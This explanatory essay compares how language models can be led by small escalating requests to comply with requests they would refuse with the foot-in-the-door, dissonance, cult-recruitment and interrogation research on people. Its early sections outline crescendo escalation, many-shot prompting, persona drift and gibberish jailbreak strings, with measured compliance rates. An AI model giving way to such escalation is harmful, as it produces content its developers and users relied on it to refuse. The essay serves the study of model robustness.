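# Gradual pressure on language models compared with the manipulation of people

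## What is being compared, and what would count as the same mechanism

Gradual pressure leads someone by small steps into an act or belief they would have refused at first. Salespeople, cult recruiters and police interrogators all use it. In the 2020s, users and researchers found that something similar works on language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that refuses a request may grant it after a series of milder ones. It is less clear whether the two cases share a mechanism or only look alike, and the answer depends largely on what "mechanism" means.

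A man asks his new neighbour to water his plants over a weekend, and she agrees. A month later he asks her to look after his dog for a fortnight, and she agrees again, though she would have refused if he had asked this first. Social psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone gets agreement to a small request to make agreement to a larger one more likely. Freedman and Fraser (1966) studied it under that name in *Compliance without pressure*.

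*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would insult the user. The model called the user a jerk 19% of the time when asked directly (the researchers' own summary gives 10%), and 100% of the time when it had first complied with a request for a milder insult, "bozo". *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, which reason before they answer, with more serious requests. Average compliance was 47% when the request was made directly and 83% when it followed an easier request of the same kind. The newer models were still susceptible, but the requests changed along with the models, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether models have become more resistant.

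### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word in a text. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything specific to a conversation must therefore come from the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies.

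Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as stateless, meaning that by default the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every new turn (one message, from the user or from the model). Some services now hold the conversation on the server so the program doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process all of it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text in such a chain as input again each time. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* describes messages and replies accumulating in full, up to a limit of as much as a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on some models, though a chat application may drop the oldest messages. Providers also cache intermediate results to save computing, which changes the cost but not what the reply depends on.

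So a model writing its tenth reply has a transcript of the previous nine but no memory of writing them. It may not have written them all, since Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude and that they can insert their own. The neighbour with the dog remembers agreeing about the plants, whereas the model reads that the assistant agreed, and would read the same text if a programmer had inserted it.

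Gradual pressure is easier to study in language models than in people, because an experimenter can change one earlier reply, hold every other word fixed and rerun the conversation a thousand times. A psychologist can't do this with a person, whose past can't be changed and affects how they respond in each new trial.

A conversation stops affecting the model when it ends, unless the operator saves notes for later sessions or trains on the transcript (OpenAI has committed not to train on what developers send through its API without their explicit consent). All the pressure discussed here works through what researchers call in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone, with no change to the weights.

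### The assistant and its refusals

A system that only predicts text will continue a ghost story or a quarrel as readily as a piece of advice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) says the simplest way to get help from such a system is to format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model fill in the assistant's next line. One early version began with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully, and the model continued the pattern.

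In post-training, which follows the stage of learning to predict text, developers adjust the model's weights to make the assistant's responses helpful and harmless. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning using a second model that has learned human preferences, and training against a written specification. The result is the assistant persona, the model's default character.

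Refusing is part of how that character behaves. A developer may put separate filters around a model, but the refusal itself is text that post-training made likely after certain requests, so it depends on the rest of the context, as every reply does. Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to three openly available models. With nothing else in the context, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When instructed to play a character likely to go along, they gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its persona. Those instructions applied the pressure all at once. Gradual pressure takes three forms.

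An escalating conversation, also called the crescendo pattern, starts with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards one the model would refuse if asked directly. In many-shot prompting, someone fills the context with many examples of a behaviour, without a gradual build-up, and the model continues it. The fourteen helpful conversations were a small, benign case of this, but the same principle could apply to bad behaviour. Persona drift happens when a model moves away from its assistant persona during a conversation, whether or not anyone intends it.

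Escalation, many-shot prompting and drift overlap. The first two are methods a user applies, while drift is a change in the model's behaviour that escalation can cause. Lu and colleagues traced some of the drift they studied to slow escalation, some to deliberate one-step attacks, and some to the subject of the conversation, without any deliberate attack. An escalating conversation also accumulates examples of the model complying, which makes it a sort of many-shot prompt written by the model itself. Because of these overlaps, a study of one form may be measuring the effects of another.

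### Complying and coming to believe

Compliance is doing or saying what someone asks, whether or not one agrees with it. Internalisation is coming to believe or value what others pressed one to say or do. A suspect who signs a false confession to get out of the interrogation room has complied. If he goes home half convinced that he committed the crime, he has also begun to internalise the confession.

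To check whether a person has internalised a change of view, one can ask again later in private, when whoever applied the pressure has gone. Each new conversation with a model starts from the same weights and an empty context, so by this standard a conversation cannot produce internalisation in a model. An experimenter can still test something weaker within a single conversation, namely whether the change is limited to the one answer under pressure or spreads to the model's other answers and its actions.

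*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately. GPT-5 shifted 72.7% of its stated beliefs when the persuader supplied relevant facts, and 65.7% when the persuader appealed to empathy. In the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the shift in behaviour hardly depended on the persuasion technique, and only cues from elites produced a small rise, to 41.1% and 43.9%. A model's stated beliefs and behaviour can evidently diverge, as a person's can, but this doesn't show that a private conviction lies behind either.

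Marks and colleagues think it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the assistant, in the way one discusses what a character in a novel believes. In this limited sense, a model can come to believe something during a conversation, because the character it is writing now holds the view. This does not tell us whether the mechanism is the same as in people.

### Behaviour, function and process

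In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical system that carries out those steps. Outward behaviour is the evidence an analysis starts from, rather than one of Marr's levels.

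A slightly different division is more useful for comparing people with models. Behaviour should be treated separately, because two systems can behave alike without being alike in any other way. Implementation can be left out, because neurons and matrix arithmetic plainly differ, and requiring a match there would settle the question in advance. That leaves three ways for the human and model cases to be alike: they can show the same pattern of behaviour, compute the same function, or use the same underlying process.

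A match in behaviour means that the same treatment moves people and models in the same direction. The match is weak if both merely agree more often after a smaller request. It is stronger if the same circumstances also strengthen, weaken or abolish the effect in both, but in places they already don't. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) reports persuasion experiments on six models, in which asking a model to state its confidence made it easier to persuade, contrary to the findings in people. The change was also not very gradual in the smallest model, where 82.5% of the changes of belief came at the first persuasive turn.

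Two systems share a function when they solve the same problem, even by different means. A difference in function can show up in behaviour, usually in the errors. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A person would have no reason to find 29 so much harder. The model probably did because it was originally trained to predict text, and 30 appears in text more often. But people and language models can also make the same errors. People tend to judge an argument valid when they like its conclusion, and language models show the same bias.

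In gradual pressure, an earlier yes might matter in roughly two ways. It might bind whoever gave it. Psychologists call this a commitment effect, a shift in later behaviour caused by one's own earlier act or statement, beyond the information it carries. Or the yes might matter only as information about what kind of exchange this is and what usually comes next. The figures from Meincke and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. In the examples they give, the cold request stands alone, while the other follows a complete exchange, so its context includes both an agreement and a finished answer of a similar kind. A model bound by its word and a model continuing a pattern would both score higher in the second case. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to keep the information the same and change who performed the earlier act.

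Process is the most demanding of the three: the same kind of representations, going through the same kind of steps. Simple addition shows how little a match in behaviour says about it. A schoolchild who adds 36 and 59 on paper gets 95, and if asked how, will explain about adding the units and carrying the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gets 95, and it also explains about carrying the 1. But when researchers traced the computation inside the model, in work summarised in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they found two paths running side by side, one arriving at a rough size for the sum and the other at its exact last digit, which the model then combined. The answer matched the child's, and so did the explanation. The procedure did not. (The comparison is with the method that schools teach; people adding in their heads may well do something messier.)

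Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, separately from learning to do them. If that is right, when a model says it agreed a second time because it wanted to be consistent, its explanation reflects how people explain such agreement and is poor evidence of what caused the model to agree.

Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal representations and seeing how its answer changes. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers Austin. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento, which shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state. A similar experiment on a model's earlier agreement would provide direct evidence about process, but it would be difficult. Anthropic reported in March 2025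 that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that it took hours of human effort to understand the results for prompts of a few tens of words. Conversations that escalate over many turns are far longer than those prompts.

### What hangs on the answer

People learn their values, and there is a long record of how those values hold up or fail under pressure. Models also learn theirs, largely from text that people wrote. If learned values give way for the same reasons in both, the human record is a guide to how stable a model's values are, which pressures to worry about, which safeguards to try, and what the early signs of trouble look like. Otherwise, the record is a weak guide, and it may mislead most where models most closely resemble people.

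Marks and colleagues argue that reasoning about the assistant in human terms should often predict its behaviour correctly, because a network that predicts what the assistant will do must carry some model of the assistant's psychology, and it builds that model from the human and fictional characters in its training text. Meincke and colleagues call models' susceptibility to persuasion "parahuman" and offer a compatible guess at its origin, that models absorb patterns of deference and consistency from human writing and human raters then reward those patterns. They add that they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

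Even proponents of the human analogy treat it as incomplete. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant persona accounts for all of a model's behaviour, and they discuss failures that have no obvious human counterpart. For example, researchers have found strings of near gibberish that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings corrupt the model's rendering of the assistant without persuading the assistant of anything. If so, experience with people could not have predicted at least one way of making a model comply.

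The best remedy would depend on the mechanism. Meincke and colleagues note that people become less susceptible to a persuasion tactic as they become aware of it. If a model's earlier agreement affects it as a commitment affects a person, pointing out the tactic should help the model too. If the earlier agreement is mainly an example to continue, a warning is just one more piece of text among many examples, and a developer might do better to remove those examples from the context. The mechanism matters less for testing, because under either one, a model that refuses a request with no earlier conversation may still agree to it on the thirtieth turn.

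## Experiments on small requests and commitment in people

Freedman and Fraser ran two experiments on householders in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man who said he worked for a consumers' group telephoned women at home and asked whether five or six men could come for two hours, go through the cupboards and list every household product in the house. Of the 36 women who heard this request without an earlier one, eight agreed.

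The same man had called another 36 women three days earlier and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Nineteen of them agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser added two more groups to find out which part of the first call mattered. In one, the caller asked whether the woman would answer his questions, thanked her if she agreed, and said he was only signing people up for now. In the other, he described his organisation and asked for nothing.

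In the second experiment a different person made each request, so familiarity with the caller could not explain the effect. The large request was to put a big, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. About two weeks earlier, someone from another organisation had asked most of the householders to display a tiny sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

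| First contact | Agreed to the large request | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: the home visit** | | |
| Questions about soap | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller never put | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| Description of the organisation only | 10 of 36 | 27.8% |
| None | 8 of 36 | 22.2% |
| **Experiment 2: the lawn sign** | | |
| Small sign, safe driving | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |
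| Petition, safe driving | 11 of 23 | 47.8% |
| Small sign, California's beauty | 10 of 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition, California's beauty | 9 of 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |

About a third of the women who received the small request in the first experiment refused it, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser still included these women in the results. Excluding them would have exaggerated the effect by comparing only women who had already agreed to a stranger's request with an unselected control group.

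Agreeing without doing anything made little difference, and chance could easily explain the gap between 12 women and 8. If giving their word were what bound people, this group should have behaved much like the women who answered the questions. It fell well short of them, with 12 against 19, though with groups this small that gap could also be due to chance.

The oddest result came from the petition about California's beauty. It did not argue for road safety and came from a different organisation, yet it nearly tripled the rate of agreement to the lawn sign. The first request therefore can't have worked only by changing householders' opinions about traffic. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had said yes once came to see themselves as people who help good causes and go along with strangers' requests. This was a guess, because they had not measured how people saw themselves, but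 it set the direction of much of the later research.

### How large the effect is on average

Textbooks still rely on these two experiments. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a section of a psychology textbook, describes the technique as working "remarkably well" and often doubling or tripling the share of people who agree. It uses Freedman and Fraser as the example.

Later studies found much smaller effects. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled them in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). The average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) found an average correlation of roughly 0.1, rising to about 0.17 when the request served a good cause and nobody had been paid for the first favour. If about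 half of the people asked agree overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% agree after a small request and 45% without one. By comparison, the correlation is about 0.32 for the soap questions versus no first call, and about 0.59 for the small driving sign versus no first contact. First experiments often overstate an effect, because results from small samples vary widely and striking results are easier to publish.

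The average of 0.1 also includes some results in the opposite direction. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, noted that techniques using two requests may raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged, and tried to predict the outcome from the information available to the person deciding. The effect also depends a good deal on who asks and when. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, made the larger request either immediately after the smaller request or two days later, using either the same requester or a new one. In three of the four combinations, people agreed more often than a control group that heard only the larger request. They agreed less often than the control group when the same person made the larger request immediately after the smaller one.

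An escalating conversation follows that last pattern, because the same user asks for more in the very next message. When Meincke and colleagues did this to language models, compliance went up. A condition that reverses the effect in people seems not to reverse it in models, which counts against a close match in behaviour, though this is only one comparison between very different requests. A person who has just done a stranger a favour may feel used when the stranger asks for another, whereas a chatbot goes to no trouble in typing a mild insult.

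Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and ran several further meta-analyses to find out which details of the procedure matter. The effect is stronger when people carry out the first request rather than just agree to it, when that request takes some effort, when someone tells them how helpful they have been, and when the second request continues the first. It weakens or reverses when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first, or when people learn that few others agreed. Burger argues that no single process explains this pattern. He lists six that a first request may trigger: self-perception, psychological reactance (the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing), conformity, consistency, attributions (the causes people assign to what they do) and commitment. Some of these make people more likely to agree and others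 less likely, and the outcome depends on which are strongest in a given situation. This explains the conflicting results, although a theory with six processes can fit many results after the fact.

### Why one yes might lead to another

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by noticing what they do. According to the theory, a woman who has just spent five minutes answering a stranger's questions concludes that she must be a helpful person, which makes her more likely to help the next caller.

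If this explanation is right, the first act has to look freely chosen, since a person who did it for money has learned nothing about her character. Paying people for the first favour does tend to remove the effect. A refusal should have the opposite effect, by teaching people that they are not the helpful kind. Snyder and Cunningham tested this by telephone in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which almost everyone would do, and another 32 to answer fifty, which almost nobody would. Later a different public-service organisation asked both groups to answer thirty questions. Compared with a control group that had received no earlier call, people agreed more often after the small request and less often after the large one.

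A refused request can also make people more likely to agree to the next one. In the door-in-the-face technique, one person asks for something huge, is turned down, and immediately asks for something smaller. Psychologists usually explain the increase in agreement by saying that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they ought to return it. Snyder and Cunningham avoided this effect by changing the organisation between calls.

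Self-perception theory also fits one result poorly. If people learn who they are from their own behaviour, those who are least sure should learn the most and show the largest foot-in-the-door effect. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter urging the president to help the homeless, and telephoned a few days later about a food drive. The usual effect appeared in students with a clear idea of who they were, but not in the others. Perhaps people absorb new evidence about themselves only when they already have a settled self-image to add it to.

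Robert Cialdini, whose popular books helped spread the idea of commitment as a tool of persuasion, explains the foot-in-the-door effect mainly by people's wish to be consistent and to look consistent to others. People who have taken a stand feel some pressure to act in line with it, especially if they took it publicly, freely and with some effort. If so, the effect should be larger in people who care more about consistency. In *Preference for Consistency*, Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) built a questionnaire to measure that preference and found the effect in people who scored high on it. The theory has more trouble explaining the result for the women in Freedman and Fraser's study who agreed to answer questions but never heard them, since they had also committed themselves.

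The two accounts also differ on whether both requests must concern the same issue. They should have to if people are defending a position, but any good cause should do if people are learning that they are helpful. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976) tested the prediction that a small request helps only when both requests concern the same issue, and similarity made no difference to compliance. The results of Freedman and Fraser's lawn-sign experiment are more mixed. Three of the four first requests did equally well, but the one that matched the second request in both subject and task did much better.

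According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts and look for a way to relieve the discomfort. Someone who has argued in public for a policy she dislikes can't take back what she said, but she can decide that the policy isn't so bad. The theory mainly applies to acts that go against a person's views, so it explains little about answering questions on soap, which conflicts with nothing most people believe.

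Dissonance and the wish for consistency would both produce a commitment effect, because in both the act matters for being the person's own and not just for the information it carries. In Bem's self-perception account, by contrast, the act serves as evidence, and an onlooker who saw it would draw the same conclusion about the person. Self-perception is therefore the easiest of the three to imagine in a language model, which could read a transcript in which the assistant has agreed and infer what that assistant is like, without needing discomfort or pride. Experiments on people can't settle whether models do this.

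### Arguing against one's own view

The main test of dissonance theory is induced compliance, in which an experimenter gets people to say or write something they disagree with and then asks what they think. In the best-known early version, by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), students spent an hour on deliberately tedious tasks and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. Those paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did. According to the theory, students paid twenty dollars had a good enough reason to tell a small lie, while those paid one dollar did not and so came to think the tasks had been all right.

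Later experiments varied choice instead of payment. Every participant writes an essay against their own view, but the experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse and just tells the other half to write it. Those who feel free to refuse can blame only themselves for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more. For decades experiments seemed to show this, and free choice became a standard part of explanations of how commitment works.

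Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of this so far in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modeled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each condition and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, far larger than psychologists normally see. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and kept 3,822 in the main analysis after excluding, among others, those who had guessed what the study was about. The journal accepted the design before anyone collected data, so the researchers couldn't choose their analysis to suit the outcome.

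In most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students opposed. According to the instructions, a university committee was considering the increase. It already had enough arguments against the rise and wanted arguments in favour, which it would read before deciding. In the free-choice group, the experimenter told each student that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for a spoken yes and gave them a form to sign. In the low-choice group, he told students to begin. A third group, also reminded that they were free to choose, wrote about other policies that a future committee might consider. Each student wrote for three to five minutes, then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

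The reminder made students feel freer to refuse (6.50 out of 9, against 4.44) but made no difference to what they thought of the fees. The average rating afterwards was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Excluding students who refused or ignored the instructions did not change this result. The results also did not vary significantly between laboratories, some of which had found the classic effect in earlier work.

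Writing the essay did have an effect. Students who had written about other policies rated the fee increase at 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below those who had freely chosen to argue for it. Most of the students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier. Compared with those earlier opinions, the free-choice group shifted by 1.00 point and the low-choice group by 0.97. The group that never argued for higher fees also shifted by 0.47, so roughly half of the change did not come from arguing against one's own view.

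The cause of the other half is open to dispute. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted while writing, which fits Festinger's theory but not Bem's, since Bem's has no role for discomfort. But if discomfort caused the change, the most uncomfortable students should have changed their views the most, and they ended up the least favourable to the increase. Perhaps the students who most disliked the idea found the essay hardest to write and were also the hardest to persuade. A simpler explanation of the change, which doesn't require dissonance and which the experiment can't rule out, is that people who have to think up reasons for something find some of them persuasive.

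Critics of the replication have focused on the low-choice group. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones observed that its members felt moderately free, with average ratings near the middle of the scale. Students today sign consent forms that stress their right to leave, so it may be hard to make them feel they have no choice. If both groups felt free, both should have changed their attitudes, as they did. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data and found that among students who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

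The replication team responded in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups, and their results were still accepted as support for the theory. The link found in the reanalysis is a correlation. A student with strong views on fees might both feel less free when told to argue for fees and be less likely to change their mind. Sleegers and colleagues also tabulated about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people in each condition, none had a preregistered analysis, and only two had public data.

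The researchers do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, and their result does not show that it is false, since they tested only one design and the objection about the low-choice group has some merit. Still, a sample this large should have detected even a modest effect of choice. Anyone who explains a language model's behaviour by analogy with people who feel bound by what they freely agreed to is relying on a part of psychology that is much less certain than it seemed in 2020.

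### Why a small step can succeed where a large one fails

Social judgement theory covers the size of the steps, which the other three theories mostly leave out. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set it out in *Social Judgment* (1961) to explain how people respond to arguments at different distances from their own views. Each person has a latitude of acceptance, the range of nearby positions they are willing to move towards. Beyond it is a range they have no firm feelings about, and then a latitude of rejection. People tend to see a position inside the latitude of acceptance as closer to their own than it is, and drift towards it. They see a position in the latitude of rejection as further away than it is, and arguing for it may have no effect or push them in the opposite direction. The more someone cares about an issue, the wider their latitude of rejection.

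This favours small steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person stands at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, considers only positions within two points of her own, and moves halfway towards any position she considers. An argument for 8 is six points away, so it does not move her. An argument for 4 moves her to 3. Arguments for 5, 6, 7 and 8 then move her to 4, 5, 6 and 7. After these five steps she is one point from a position she would have dismissed at the start.

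The trick works only if her latitude of acceptance moves along with her position. If it stays between 0 and 4, gradual persuasion can lead her to 4 but no further, because she will never consider an argument for anything beyond that. Social judgement theory treats people's own position as the anchor for their judgements, which suggests that the range does move, but experiments that present a single message can't show whether it does.

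The best-known test of distance used a single message. In Bochner and Insko's *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change* (1966), students read an essay arguing that people need less than the usual eight hours of sleep. The recommended amount varied between students, down to no sleep at all. Opinions shifted most at one hour a night when the essay came from a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and at three when it came from the director of a YMCA. More extreme figures changed opinions less, as the theory predicts, but the most effective step was very large in both cases. When people don't feel strongly about a question, a trusted source can apparently ask for nearly everything at once, so small steps should help most on matters people care about, or when they don't trust whoever is asking.

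Social judgement theory explains the foot-in-the-door effect poorly. The theory concerns positions on a single issue, but householders who had signed a petition about California's beauty became more willing to display a sign about driving, a different issue. People can also do what a stranger asks without coming any closer to the stranger's view. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding how beliefs shift over a long discussion, while the foot-in-the-door experiments are more useful for understanding how people respond to growing requests.

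Neither line of research tested whether people would do things they would be ashamed of. The foot-in-the-door experiments asked for surveys, signs and small good deeds, and a modest average increase in agreement to these is weak evidence about whether the same steps could lead someone into real wrongdoing. Freedman and Fraser did not ask whether the owners of the lawn signs had come to value road safety. The students who wrote in favour of higher fees were still firmly against them, scoring 2.60 out of 9, and the researchers asked them within minutes of writing, so it is not known whether even that small shift lasted. Evidence of changes in what people value has to come from pressure that lasts much longer and demands far more of them. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, therefore draws on evidence from outside the laboratory, about military conscription,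 fraternity hazing and groups that gathered around a prophecy.

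## Cult recruitment and police interrogation

During the Korean War, Chinese camp staff spent up to three years trying to convert American prisoners to communism. Some of the men signed peace petitions, recorded radio broadcasts or informed on each other, and 21 refused to go home when the war ended. Newspapers blamed "brainwashing", a word that had entered English only in 1950. Nobody could ethically repeat this as an experiment, so the camps remain one of the best sources on what happens when someone controls nearly every part of people's lives and tries to change their beliefs.

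Edgar Schein, a psychologist then working for the US Army, interviewed prisoners on their release in 1953 and published his findings in 1956. He described how the Chinese broke up the men's ties to one another. They moved officers and other natural leaders to separate camps, rewarded informers and held back much of the mail. They also started with trivial demands and increased them as the men got used to answering. In Cialdini's later retelling, a prisoner might agree that the United States was not perfect, then write a list of its faults, read the list to a discussion group, and expand it into an essay that the camp broadcast under his name.

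The men had other reasons to go along, and some may have signed petitions simply because they were hungry. More than a third of the American prisoners died, mostly of hunger, cold and disease in the first year, and the survivors depended on the camp staff for food, medicine and any chance of going home.

Many prisoners complied to some degree, but very few changed their minds. Army researchers later estimated that about 15% had collaborated to a serious degree, 5% had actively resisted, and the rest had done as little as they could get away with. Schein concluded that the programme had some success in getting cooperation but, considering how much effort the Chinese put into it, had failed to change beliefs. The 21 who stayed behind were about one in 200 of the roughly 4,400 American survivors, and most of them later came home. Some had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear going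 back, so even the 21 may not all have been converts.

These measures are rough because a prisoner could go home with changed views and keep quiet about them. Those who spoke to Army interviewers in 1953 knew that admitting to communist sympathies could get them into serious trouble.

In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the Chinese authorities called thought reform, in prisons and "revolutionary colleges" in mainland China. His 1961 book about it listed eight features of such a setting, including control over whom people talk to, constant confession, slogans that close off further thought, and a rule that doctrine outranks a person's own experience. Lifton thought that together these could break down people's sense of who they were and replace it with another. Even so, few of the Westerners he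 interviewed became lasting converts.

The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to religious groups that held nobody prisoner. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), written with Janja Lalich, she argued that a cult can bring about thought reform by controlling people's time and surroundings, hiding where the process leads, and changing them one step at a time. On this view, almost anyone could be susceptible. In 1987 the American Psychological Association had declined to endorse a report by a task force that Singer chaired because it lacked scientific rigour, in the association's view. The association also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the question itself.

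### Joining the Unification Church

Much of the argument about cults in the 1970s and 1980s concerned the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Outsiders called its members Moonies. A member would start a conversation with a stranger and invite them to dinner. The church would then invite them to a two-day workshop, then to longer ones of up to 21 days, and finally to become full-time members, who lived together and spent the day raising money or recruiting.

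Chris Edwards went through these stages in California and wrote a memoir, which The New York Review of Books reviewed. The only cards he could send home had little clowns and puppy dogs on them, and another member listened in when he telephoned. In his fourth week he gave the group his "one oh-oh", or 100 percent, and took pride in teaching newcomers the beliefs he had only just acquired. He was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner. By then everyone around him shared his beliefs, so leaving would have meant losing his companions as well as those beliefs.

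A memoir by someone who joined can show how the stages work when they succeed, but not how often they succeed. To find out how often, Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied people who came to workshops in the London area, whether or not they went on to join, for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). In a catalogue of religious surveys, Field records her samples from 1978 and 1979 as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

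Barker also saw the recruiting herself. Members never left guests alone and showered them with attention. In Liverpool someone told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), only 10% of those who got as far as a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

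Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* gives rougher figures, with fewer than 25% joining for more than a week and 5% still full-time after a year. According to the same passage, less than one in 200 of all visitors to a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. Whichever figures are right, the great majority of guests went home and did not return. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker accepted that brainwashing might explain an occasional case but rejected it as a general explanation of membership.

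These counts weaken the stronger claims about cults. If the workshops could override people's judgement, most guests should have joined, especially since they were already interested enough to give up a weekend. But hardly any of the 4% would have devoted themselves full-time to the Unification Church if nobody had approached them. The workshops may have strongly affected a few people and barely affected the rest, in which case Singer could be partly right about those few.

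In the American study *Psychological induction into the large-group*, people took a set of psychological tests at several points during a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. The 29% who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who had left. In the end 9% joined the church, and they had weaker personal ties outside it than the people who dropped out late.

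Part of what looks like gradual persuasion is therefore gradual sorting. Each new invitation is a chance to leave, and people who dislike the group take it. Those who remain on the last day would look more convinced than the original guests even if no one had changed. Freedman and Fraser corrected for this by counting the people who refused the first request, but a study that starts from people who joined can't do that.

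Former members also have reasons to remember events in a particular way. In the 1970s and 1980s some parents hired "deprogrammers" to argue their children out of a group, sometimes after abducting them. Deprogrammers taught those who left this way that they had joined because the group had taken control of their minds. Singer's evidence came largely from former members, and those who talk to a clinician are more likely to have suffered, since someone who drifted away after a few uneventful months has little reason to see one. Current members are no more neutral, since they have given up a great deal for the group and would like to think they chose it freely.

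### How an interrogation produces a confession

Police interrogation applies pressure over hours, and the suspect usually can't leave. The Reid technique, which John Reid developed with Fred Inbau from the 1940s onwards, has influenced American police more than any other method. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews how it works and how it can go wrong. The investigator first interviews the suspect to judge whether he is lying, partly from signs such as slouching or looking away, which research has found to be unreliable. Ordinary people can tell truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and training doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. Some innocent people therefore go on to the second stage, by which time the investigator has decided that they are guilty.

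The second stage takes place in a small, bare room without windows, away from the suspect's family and friends. The investigator states flatly that the suspect did it, cuts off his denials and presents evidence, which American law allows him to invent. Then he offers sympathy. He might suggest that the victim provoked the suspect, or that nobody could raise a family on such low pay without stealing. Psychologists call this minimisation. It leads up to a question with two answers that both admit the act, such as whether the suspect is a cold-blooded killer or the death was an accident. Once the suspect picks the milder answer, the investigator tries to turn it into a full statement, with details and an order of events.

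*The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) draws on earlier work by Leo and Richard Ofshe to describe police interrogation in two steps. The investigator first convinces the suspect that denial won't work, then offers reasons to confess, which range from a clear conscience to a shorter sentence. On this account, people confess because it looks like their best option, given what the investigator has led them to believe.

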